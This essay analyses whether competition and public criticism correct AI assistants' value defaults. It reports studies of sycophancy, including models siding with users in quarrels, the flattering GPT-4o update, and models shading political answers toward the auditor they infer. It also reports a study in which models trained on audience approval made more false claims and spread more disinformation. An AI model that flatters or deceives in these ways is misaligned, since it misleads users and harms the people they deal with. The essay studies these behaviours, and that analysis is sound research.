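*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared the sentences that models selected from 120 web documents with those that ordinary readers had highlighted for their own purposes. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, agreement between human readers was about 0.04. Agreement between Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which come from different companies, was 0.259, almost as high as the 0.272 between two runs of GPT-5.4. Two models from 2024 had an agreement of 0.056, compared with 0.178 for two from 2026.

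These results support the finding about values only indirectly, because models that all output "oak" might still differ on duty and ambition. A shared default could also be a good one. But if it is bad, a user has little to gain by switching models. Rahman and colleagues' experiment is a small example, because someone who disliked ChatGPT's push toward ambition would have found the same push in Claude and Gemini.

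Competition may itself produce some of this similarity. Suppose 60 percent of users prefer one default and 40 percent another, everyone uses some assistant, and each developer offers a single default. If two equally good developers both offer the majority's default, each gets half the market. Neither switches to the minority's default, because that would reduce its share to 40 percent. If three developers all offer the majority's default, each gets a third, so one can gain users by switching to serve the 40 percent. If only 10 percent of users wanted a default, there would have to be more than ten developers before one could gain users by switching to it.

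### What users reward

Sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users or praise them too much, is the best-studied default that users may like although it harms them or others. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51 percent of the time on average.

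Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in such a quarrel and read a response that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right than those whose chatbot disapproved, and were about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels. When people wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50 percent of those who had been flattered apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of the others.

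People nevertheless preferred the flattering responses. They rated them 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and said they were about 13 percent more likely to return with similar questions. Telling people whether a response came from a person or an AI changed how much they trusted it, but not how much it influenced them. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

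Their comparison may overstate how attractive flattery would be in an ordinary market. The other chatbot told people that their behaviour was unjustified, which few would enjoy, whereas a real competitor could simply be neutral. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one that challenged their views. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 percent chose the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one tended to say that it gave the most objective advice.

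In the same team's three-week study, people who had used the flattering AI reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions than those who had used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. This possible harm is small, but users could easily fail to trace it to the chatbot, in which case they would not leave over it.

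Users don't want unlimited flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people used a chatbot without knowing its model or instructions, then said whether they wanted the same one or a different one for a later task. The researchers carried out the choice for some of them, so the answers had consequences. The results were strong evidence that users don't want more flattery than the ordinary model already gave. The paper notes that this would be expected if companies had already adjusted their models to the amount users like. Together with the other experiments, this result suggests that competition limits flattery to what users enjoy, which may well be more than is good for them or for the people they have quarrelled with.

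Users who mainly check the answers that surprise them could encourage AI companies to build flattering AI, even if nobody wants or enjoys the flattery. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, model a company that wants its AI to look as reliable as advertised to a user who doesn't know how reliable it is on a given subject. Suppose the user checks half of the answers that surprise them but only a tenth of those that match what they already believed. The user is then five times less likely to catch a mistake that matches their beliefs than one that surprises them. Cheng and Reshidi prove that if users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than others, the company's best policy always involves some flattery. If users check all answers at the same rate, its best policy is to exaggerate instead, pushing answers away from what the user believes.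 In their model, no pattern of checking makes complete honesty the best policy.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o. When it introduced GPT-5 in ChatGPT that August and removed GPT-4o, many users who liked the older model protested, and some described it as losing a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and it kept the model in ChatGPT until February 2026.

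The protest over GPT-4o's removal was a use of voice, but it was effective partly because subscribers could cancel. It shows that a developer can face pressure to restore a default as well as to remove one, though it doesn't prove that people wanted flattery, since some missed GPT-4o's writing style or had built their work around it. A company that made its assistant more candid for its users' own good could expect similar protests and could lose users to competitors.

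### What business buyers reward

Many people use AI through a business that has chosen the model for them. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party examined why American companies choose Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. It found that companies chose them because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as capable as the best models. Demirer and colleagues had found open models to be 90 percent cheaper than closed ones of similar ability.

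Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees concentrated on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The three companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The findings show which qualities win customers in a large part of the market, but they do not show that companies would ignore values where they mattered, because political or moral defaults matter little in most of this work. The committees also warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations fail to detect, and buyers can hardly reward or punish differences they cannot detect.

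According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), a modified version of Alibaba's Qwen model helps Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. A guest who dislikes the assistant's manner cannot choose another model without giving up Airbnb. Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so those developers would lose no direct income if the two companies stopped using their models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months.

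If a model's weights are open, a company that dislikes a default can correct it by retraining the model, without waiting for the developer. But the company probably has no reason to do so if the default bothers neither it nor its customers.

### When competition would serve users

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) proves that competition can serve a user well even if every developer has its own aims. Its example is a doctor who gets advice from AI models made by drug companies. Suppose half of the patients do best on drug A and half on drug B, and the right drug is worth 8 to a patient and the wrong one 6. Each company values every prescription of its own drug at 3 more than the patient's benefit and every prescription of its rival's at 3 less. These biases cancel out, so the average of the two companies' values exactly matches what the doctor wants.

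If each company's model always recommends its own drug, the doctor gets an average of 7 from following either model. If the doctor uses company A's model, company B gets an average of only 4, because every patient takes A's drug. If B offered an honest model instead, the doctor would switch to it, and B would get 11 from patients who take its drug and 5 from the others, an average of 8. B therefore has a reason to be honest, and A cannot win the doctor back with worse advice.

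The general argument is a proof by contradiction. Suppose the user ends up worse off than they would with a perfectly aligned model. Any developer could then win the user by offering such a model. If no developer wants to, none of them would gain from the outcome it leads to. But the user's interests are a weighted average of the developers' interests, so the user wouldn't gain either, which contradicts the assumption that the user would be better off with that model.

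The condition for this result is that some weighted average of the developers' interests, with no negative weights, comes close to the user's. In symbols, if *u* is the user's payoff from an action and *U*<sub>i</sub> is developer *i*'s, there must be weights *w*<sub>i</sub> adding up to 1 and a constant *c* such that

|Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>*U*<sub>i</sub> + *c* − *u*| ≤ ε

for every action and every state of the world. The user then gets at least what a perfectly aligned model would provide, minus 2ε. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the best average is never off by more than 0.05, the user loses at most 0.1.

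The developers' biases therefore have to offset one another, because a bias they all share remains in every weighted average. Suppose an evening with friends would be worth 8 to a user half the time and 2 the other half, while an evening with a chatbot is always worth 6. A user who can't tell in advance which evenings will be good will stay with the chatbot and get 6. Honest advice about when to go out would raise the user's average to 7. But if every developer gains 3 on top of the user's benefit from each evening of chatting, it gets 9 by giving no advice and an average of 8.5 by giving honest advice, so none of them offers it.

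In this model, developers care about what users do but earn nothing from being chosen. If winning a user brought in a subscription worth more than 0.5, a developer without that user would have a reason to give the honest advice. Collina and colleagues' result may therefore understate what competition can do when users pay for the service. Advertising revenue would strengthen the shared bias, since it depends on how much time users spend.

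To test the condition, Collina and colleagues compared people's answers to American opinion surveys with those of nine language models. The best weighted combination of models came closer to a person's opinions than the best single model, and adding more models generally helped. They also generated 100 versions of an AI judge of moral dilemmas. The best combination had about 52 percent less error than the best single version. In that test, however, the "human" was also a language model, and the judges differed only in the wording of their instructions. These results make the condition plausible for some opinions. They cannot show that today's developers have offsetting interests, and the growing similarity of their models is a reason to doubt that they do.

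*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to many users with different aims. If developers can treat each user differently, competition serves every user nearly as well as an aligned model with only the information common to all the developers. This result requires a condition much like the original one to hold for each user. If every user must get the same model, as with open weights, the models can tell users almost nothing useful in some equilibria. A developer may withhold information from everyone because it dislikes what some users would do with it.

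Personalisation helps competition in theory, but the stored details it relies on also make it harder for users to leave a developer. The theory omits this difficulty because it assumes that users examine every developer's model and freely pick the best one.

Another assumption, more important for values, is that the user's aims are fixed before any conversation and the AI can change only what the user knows. In human–AI value feedback, the aims change too. If users came to want what the developers wanted, their interests would match perfectly, and the condition would hold even if no developer had changed its model. The theorem would then guarantee that competition gave users what they had learned to want.

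### When competition would reward deception

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens to models that compete for an audience's approval. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of twenty people with different personalities, who chose the message they preferred from each pair. El and Zou then trained the two models on the winning messages. In one version, the models also learned to predict what the audience would think of each message.

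The table gives the results for that version. Before training, a model would win 50 percent of contests against an identical copy of itself. The harm figures are the percentages of messages in which GPT-4o detected the problem, before and after training.

| Task | Contests won after training | Harm | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen 50.5%, Llama 55.9% | False claims about the product | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
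| Elections | Qwen 53.0%, Llama 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Elections | as above | Populist rhetoric | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Social media | Qwen 57.5%, Llama 52.4% | Encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |
| Social media | as above | Disinformation | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |

Harm increased in nine of the ten cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. The exception was Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell by more than a quarter.

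The increases can look larger than they are. El and Zou report a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation in Qwen's posts, from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of them. In sales, Llama won about 6 more contests in every 100 but made false claims in only 0.3 more pitches in every 100, so these can explain at most a small part of its success. People also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons. Most of what they liked must have been something other than false claims, and an honest seller could have offered it too. A link between misconduct and success is more plausible in the elections, where the rise in populist rhetoric was about the same size as Qwen's gain in votes.

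El and Zou describe a market with almost none of the protections that Collina and colleagues assume. The audience chose between messages by their appeal and could not later discover that the case was not silicone, return it, and avoid the seller. Real customers sometimes can, and the law also punishes false advertising. The two papers are therefore compatible. Competition can push models toward honesty when users can judge how well the advice serves them and the developers' biases offset one another, but it may favour appealing falsehoods when users judge messages only by their appeal.

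They also differ in who the customer is. A drug company's model has to satisfy the doctor who uses it, whereas a sales model has to satisfy the seller, even though the buyer in the watch case is the one harmed if it lies. A developer that made its sales model more scrupulous could lose sellers to a competitor, even if every buyer would be better off.

### Defaults that competition would remove or keep

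Competition should remove a default that many users dislike and can recognise, as long as some capable rival offers an assistant without it. An assistant that lectured people whenever they asked for a recipe would probably not last, nor would one that flattered users so heavily that most found it insincere. A default that bothers only a small group could survive until there are many developers or until assistants adapt to each user.

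Competition is much less likely to remove defaults that users come to like. Suppose a new default causes a user 10 units of annoyance in the first month, and this falls by 2 units each month as they get used to it, for a total of 10 + 8 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 30. A user who finds switching as bad as 20 units of annoyance would gain by leaving at once. One who finds it as bad as 40 would stay, and after five months the default would no longer annoy them. If they then come to prefer it, any developer that removes it risks losing them, so competition keeps the default in place.

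Whether such an equilibrium is a failure depends on which of the four standards for inferior values one applies. If fully informed users would object to the default, or if it damages their health, a rival could try to profit by changing its own default and publishing the evidence. But it would have to pay for the research, and every other developer could make the same change and advertise the same findings. The rival's profit might therefore be too small to justify the cost, even if the social gain were large.

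Competition also tends to keep defaults that harm people other than the user. Suppose a user has quarrelled with a friend and values a flattering answer 5 units more than a candid one, but the flattering answer leaves the friend without an apology, which is a loss of 8 units to the friend. Candour would bring a net social gain of 3 units. But the friend is not the customer, and a developer that chose candour would lose the user to one that did not. Personalisation would not help, because it fits the assistant more closely to the user, who already gets the answer they prefer.

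Nearly half of the people in Ibrahim and colleagues' test preferred a neutral or challenging chatbot, so there is a market for assistants that don't flatter. Competing developers would probably offer these assistants to the people who want them and keep offering flattering ones to everyone else.

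## Whether criticism would correct bad value defaults

When a chatbot flatters one person in a quarrel, the other may never get an apology. The second person is not the chatbot's customer and so cannot punish the company by leaving, but they can still complain. Criticism, which Hirschman called voice, is open to people who buy nothing, and critics can object to defaults that users enjoy. Criticism might therefore correct some defaults that competition would keep.

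The classic case for relying on criticism is *On Liberty* (1859), by the philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill thought people can correct their mistakes through experience and discussion, and that they need discussion because the meaning of facts is rarely obvious without it. He argued that anyone who silences an opinion assumes they cannot be wrong. The silenced opinion may be true, or it may hold a part of the truth that the accepted one lacks. Even if it is false, arguing against it reminds people why they believe what they do.

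Applied to AI defaults, the argument needs four premises:

1. Some people can see the error.
2. They are free to point it out and can reach an audience.
3. What they say can change enough minds.
4. Somebody then has both the power and a reason to change the default.

Mill himself called the belief that truth always wins a pleasant falsehood, and noted that reformers had tried and failed at least twenty times before Luther to start the Reformation. He hoped that people would keep rediscovering a suppressed truth until one of them did so at a favourable time, which could take centuries.

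The fourth premise favours the remediability critique more in the case of AI than in any of the earlier cases. Nobody could change the QWERTY keyboard without retraining typists, and foot-binding ended only when millions of families stopped. An AI developer can change a default by retraining the model or editing its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation), and users don't have to learn anything or act together. Critics therefore only have to persuade one company. Organising the change takes almost no effort, so even a modest improvement could pass the remediability test.

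Critics have little financial reason to try to correct a bad value default. Someone who spends a week documenting one gains no more from its removal than millions of people who did nothing. But a week's work costs much less than subsidising a new standard, and journalists and academics get paid to do it.

The developer cannot undo the effects the old default has already had. Suppose two years of use have shifted people's priorities, and the shift fades by 5 percent of what remains each month after the developer removes the default. Half of it would remain after 13 months. In a value equilibrium, where people also reinforce one another's new priorities, it might never fade. This matters only for defaults with lasting effects, and the shift that Rahman and colleagues measured was almost gone by the next task.

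Text that people have already written also stays online. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) compares the same authors' online comments before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, and reports that their political positions became more polarised while their tone became milder. Other events could explain part of the change, but later models can still learn from whatever ChatGPT contributed.

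### The flattering update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reported complaints from users, AI experts and former executives. By Sunday, by OpenAI's account, the company had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it edited the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the correction reached a great many people within a week.

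Before the release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. It had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call" and committed to blocking future releases over concerns about behaviour, even when A/B tests look good.

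There is a good case that the critics were right by two of the four standards for inferior values, and did not just dislike something that other people enjoyed. Fuelling anger and impulsive decisions threatens people's health and relationships, which nearly everyone wants to protect. And many users who were pleased by the praise would probably have objected if they had known that almost any idea received it. OpenAI's published rules also discouraged sycophancy, so the critics were asking the company to follow a standard it had already accepted.

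Yet loud complaints also persuaded OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o that August, after it had removed the model. No one could tell from the number of complaints which of the two decisions was better for users. Evidence about what happened to people who used each version could have shown this, but OpenAI published none.

The April update was also unusually easy to notice, because the model changed within days and people could remember how it had behaved the week before. If the model had become just as flattering gradually over two years, there might have been no outcry.

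### Political slant

Complaints about political slant are harder to judge, because people disagree about what an unslanted answer would be. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed Americans anonymous answers from different models on 30 political issues and asked which way the answers leaned. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) summarises 180,126 evaluations of 24 models by 10,007 people. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. Google's Gemini models seemed the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Instructing a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant.

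The researchers repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that this time Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, came out furthest to the left. Musk is well known for disliking "woke" AI, so a company's owner evidently can't always get the default he wants. Hall also notes that hasty changes at xAI had led Grok to call itself "MechaHitler", so a company that can correct a default in days can also make it worse in days.

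Hall argues that contested political questions have no correct answer against which to measure bias. His strongest evidence that the slant was a fault is that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers much higher in quality. People who enjoy being told they were right in a quarrel apparently don't want to be told the same about politics. If so, both sides want neutrality on these questions, and most of the models fell short of it.

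Whether an answer seems neutral depends on who rates it. British readers in 1750 would probably have rated an answer recommending abolition of the slave trade as badly slanted. Hall accepts that neutrality and truth are different, and wants models to take a position where the evidence is overwhelming.

The US government made a much louder complaint. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order doesn't apply to private customers, but the government is the technology industry's biggest buyer, as Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) points out. The threat of losing its business gave the complaint unusual force.

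Part of the order describes errors that almost anyone would recognise. One model had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and Vikings, when asked for pictures of them. Whatever their politics, people who ask for such pictures normally want them to be accurate. But the order also names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as a dogma for models to avoid, includes ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism under that heading, and mentions no conservative dogma. That part looks much more like one side imposing its preference, and no survey of accuracy could justify it. Brookings warns against embedding conservative values in AI under the guise of neutrality. The order's practical requirements are milder, since companies can comply by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or evaluations.

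Developers responded to this kind of criticism with tests of their own. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested its models on about 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political angles each. A version of GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults, such as presenting political opinions as the model's own or covering one side more fully. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for bias than earlier ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses showed any political bias, but that figure is low partly because few conversations concern politics. If one response in a thousand concerned politics, up to a tenth of those responses could be biased without exceeding the estimate.

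A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reported a test with 1,350 pairs of requests for help, with the two requests in each pair written from opposite sides of an issue. A model scored well if it helped both sides equally. Fortune (2025) presented the release as a response to the administration's campaign. The campaign can only be part of the explanation, since Anthropic had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024.

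*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models all leaned left on three political questionnaires. But their answers shifted to the right when the person asking appeared to be a conservative Republican, and the models that leaned furthest left shifted the most. Answers to such questionnaires therefore depend partly on who the model thinks is asking.

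The table compares results from the Political Compass Test, one of these questionnaires, with Anthropic's scores.

| Model | Political Compass Test (−2 is furthest left, 2 is furthest right) | Anthropic's even-handedness score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | −1.23 (Flash version) | 97% (Pro version) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | between −1.10 and −1.18 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | between −1.10 and −1.18 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.42 | 66% |

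Llama had the most centrist opinions and was the least even-handed. Gemini was furthest left on the questionnaire, but Americans considered it the most neutral. Grok 4 scored 96 percent on Anthropic's even-handedness test, although Americans had placed Grok furthest left. The model versions differ somewhat, but the results probably conflict mainly because choosing an opinion on a questionnaire, helping both sides write an essay and answering an ordinary question are different tasks. Critics can find a measure that shows bias in almost any model, and its developer can usually find another that doesn't. The questionnaires and the public's ratings agree on the direction of the lean, so the critics had noticed a real one, but how far developers have since corrected it depends on the measure.

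Criticism can also protect users when the default stays the same. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that a model is less able to persuade people who think it is politically biased. Republicans in the experiment received a warning that systems like ChatGPT leaned left, while another warning described the same systems as leaning right. The two warnings are unlikely to both be correct, so a warning may make people distrust good advice as well as bad.

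### The rewriting of OpenAI's Model Spec

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The new version drops most of the style guidance. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it keeps objectivity as a default. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one just because they would probably like to hear it.

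Criticism may have had little to do with OpenAI's rewrite of its Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives a different reason, that more capable models need to understand people's intentions in situations their instructions don't cover. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) connects the rule about objectivity with growing criticism of flattery, a link that is plausible but hard to confirm. OpenAI also asked the public where they disagreed with the balance it had struck.

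An earlier survey shows more clearly how public criticism reaches OpenAI's Model Spec. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to each of several sensitive prompts. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and its rankings matched people's about 80 percent of the time. The two differed mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

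OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It had a fair reason not to simply follow the majority. People who judge one answer at a time have no reason to consider risks such as mass political manipulation, which appear only when millions of people can get the same kind of answer. But this also means the company decides which criticisms count. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't show participants the final proposals, and that a process with so many automated parts may not seem legitimate.

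In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions of the Model Spec line by line. He found them similar in substance but objected to the loss of two sections, "love humanity" and "be curious", which OpenAI had counted as style. If OpenAI restored them, it might be correcting a mistake or only satisfying an articulate reader. Researchers could investigate which by giving users models trained on each version for several months, then comparing the users' health, their friendships and how they felt about decisions they had made with the model's help.

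The Spec's standard for what is good for a user resembles that of fully informed preferences. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or more time to think, but it should not treat its guess as the user's decision. This rule makes it harder for a model to impose its own idea of what people really want. But if an earlier default has already changed a user's values, the model will follow the changed values.

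OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the document, so critics who win a change to the text still have to check whether the models' behaviour has changed.

### When the critics share the default

Mill's argument is weaker if critics have learned their standards from what they are supposed to criticise. He recognised this general problem, remarking that the causes that make someone a Churchman in London would have made them a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. AI could affect all four premises at once. A default that has shaped people's sense of what is reasonable will look like common sense to potential critics. Those who do object may write their complaint with an assistant that changes its tone, as in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues. Readers may ask the same assistant whether the complaint is fair, and the developer may test the complaint on users who are used to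 the default.

The developers' bias tests already have this weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI each used their own model as the main grader, and OpenAI's grader applied OpenAI's rules. Anthropic checked its results with GPT-5 as a second grader, and the two models agreed 92 percent of the time on even-handedness, compared with 85 percent for human raters in a similar exercise. This shows the grading was consistent, but models trained on similar text may agree because they miss the same things. Hall argues that companies should not grade themselves, and reports that models' judgements of slant often differ from those of Americans.

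That difference is also mildly reassuring, because in 2025 members of both parties could still see a slant in the models' answers. If the models had already reshaped Americans' idea of neutrality, people would have rated those answers as neutral.

One reply to the objection is that an equilibrium rarely includes everybody. Religious communities, people who avoid AI and professions with their own strict codes can keep other standards alive. Mill valued what he called experiments of living partly for this reason. But a group isolated enough to keep its own values may have trouble getting anyone else to listen.

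Readers can also compare an assistant's recommendations with older texts, since no chatbot influenced a book printed in 1950. This works less well if a reader finds the book through the assistant and reads only the assistant's summary. Old books preserve old prejudices too, so a disagreement between the book and the assistant doesn't show which is right.

Models from other countries can reveal a default that all the domestic ones share. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 issues, including the Kashmir conflict and China's treatment of the Uyghurs. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, consistently supported the Chinese government, while the others mostly took the opposite position. A user who compared DeepSeek with one of the others could learn that the question was in dispute. But all nine models leaned the same way on 8 of the 24 issues.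 On the Political Compass Test, DeepSeek-R1's average score was −1.23, the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash's, so switching to the Chinese model would not have revealed the overall lean. Changing the language of the prompt altered the models' positions more than any other method the researchers tried, which gives critics an easy way to look for hidden defaults.

The most promising reply is to measure today's values against records from before AI could have influenced them. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* compares models' answers with survey respondents' answers by calculating how many would have to change, and by how much, for the two sets to match. The same calculation could compare a population with its own past. Suppose 50 percent of people in an old survey agreed with a statement, 30 percent were unsure and 20 percent disagreed, and today the figures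 are 20, 30 and 50. To match the two surveys, 30 percent of the answers would have to move two steps, from agree to disagree, which averages 0.6 steps per person. The largest possible difference is 2 steps per person, so the normalised distance is 0.3.

Such a figure shows that values have moved, but not that AI moved them or that the new values are worse. Researchers could learn more by asking a new sample in 2030 to rate the same answers that Americans rated in 2025. If an answer that looked slanted in 2025 looks neutral in 2030, the public has changed. If the old answers still look slanted and the new models' answers don't, the developers have probably corrected the slant.

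These replies hold even if AI has influenced every critic, as long as critics have different influences and some of them can consult a record that the current default did not shape.

### The abolition of the British slave trade

The campaign against the British slave trade is a useful historical test, because its leaders grew up in a society that had long accepted the trade and profited from it. Dissenting communities and older texts both contributed. A few Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, protested against slavery in 1688, appealing to the biblical rule of treating others as one would wish to be treated, though defenders of slavery quoted the Bible too. The Quakers' main meeting in Philadelphia did not forbid its members to own slaves until 1776.

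In 1787, twelve men, nine of them Quakers, founded a committee in London to abolish the slave trade. Thomas Clarkson collected evidence from sailors, and Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, published his autobiography in 1789. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures. The House of Commons voted that year to end the trade gradually, but the House of Lords delayed, and Parliament did not ban the trade until 1807. Parliament could have changed the law at any time, but the committee needed twenty years to persuade it. People in Britain's colonies remained enslaved until the 1830s, when Parliament paid their owners £20 million in compensation and gave the freed people nothing.

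Historians disagree about whether Britain's 1807 ban on the slave trade went against its economic interests. Eric Williams, in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), argued that the sugar colonies had been in decline since American independence and were producing more than they could sell, so the reformers succeeded once slavery was no longer profitable. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave colonies were becoming more valuable to British trade up to 1807. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost it about 1.8 percent of national income a year for sixty years.

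If Williams was right, criticism works mainly against practices that are no longer profitable, and it would do little to change an AI default that keeps users subscribing. Drescher has better evidence on the state of the colonies in 1807, and it suggests that criticism can defeat a profitable practice. But the abolitionists used more than moral argument. In 1806 they won a ban on supplying slaves to foreign colonies by presenting it as a measure against Britain's enemies in the war with France.

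Abolition may also have depended on a good deal of luck. Christopher Leslie Brown argues in *Moral Capital* (2006) that antislavery opinions were common long before anyone organised around them, and that the American Revolution gave Britons a new reason to act by casting doubt on their empire's moral standing. The philosopher William MacAskill drew on this work in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to argue that abolition was not inevitable. But Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual emancipation in 1780 and Denmark decided in 1792 to end its slave trade, so the idea did not depend on one committee in London. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, but Napoleon restored it in 1802. Similar criticism seems to have arisen in several places, but its success depended heavily on local politics.

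The remediability test counts everyone's gains and losses, including those of the enslaved people on the ships, who would have given anything they had to stop the slave trade. Counting them changes the verdict on abolition. Planters could have described it as a loud minority imposing its preference, and a survey of British voters in 1780 might have supported them. The enslaved people had no vote and could not buy their freedom from the traders, so they depended on critics to make others count them.

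The abolitionists also had the advantage that their opponents, the planters, had no influence over how Clarkson found his witnesses or worded his case. The planters had money, seats in Parliament and pamphlets of their own, but James Phillips, a Quaker and a member of the abolitionists' committee, printed the committee's pamphlets. Critics of an AI default may lack this independence from what they are criticizing.
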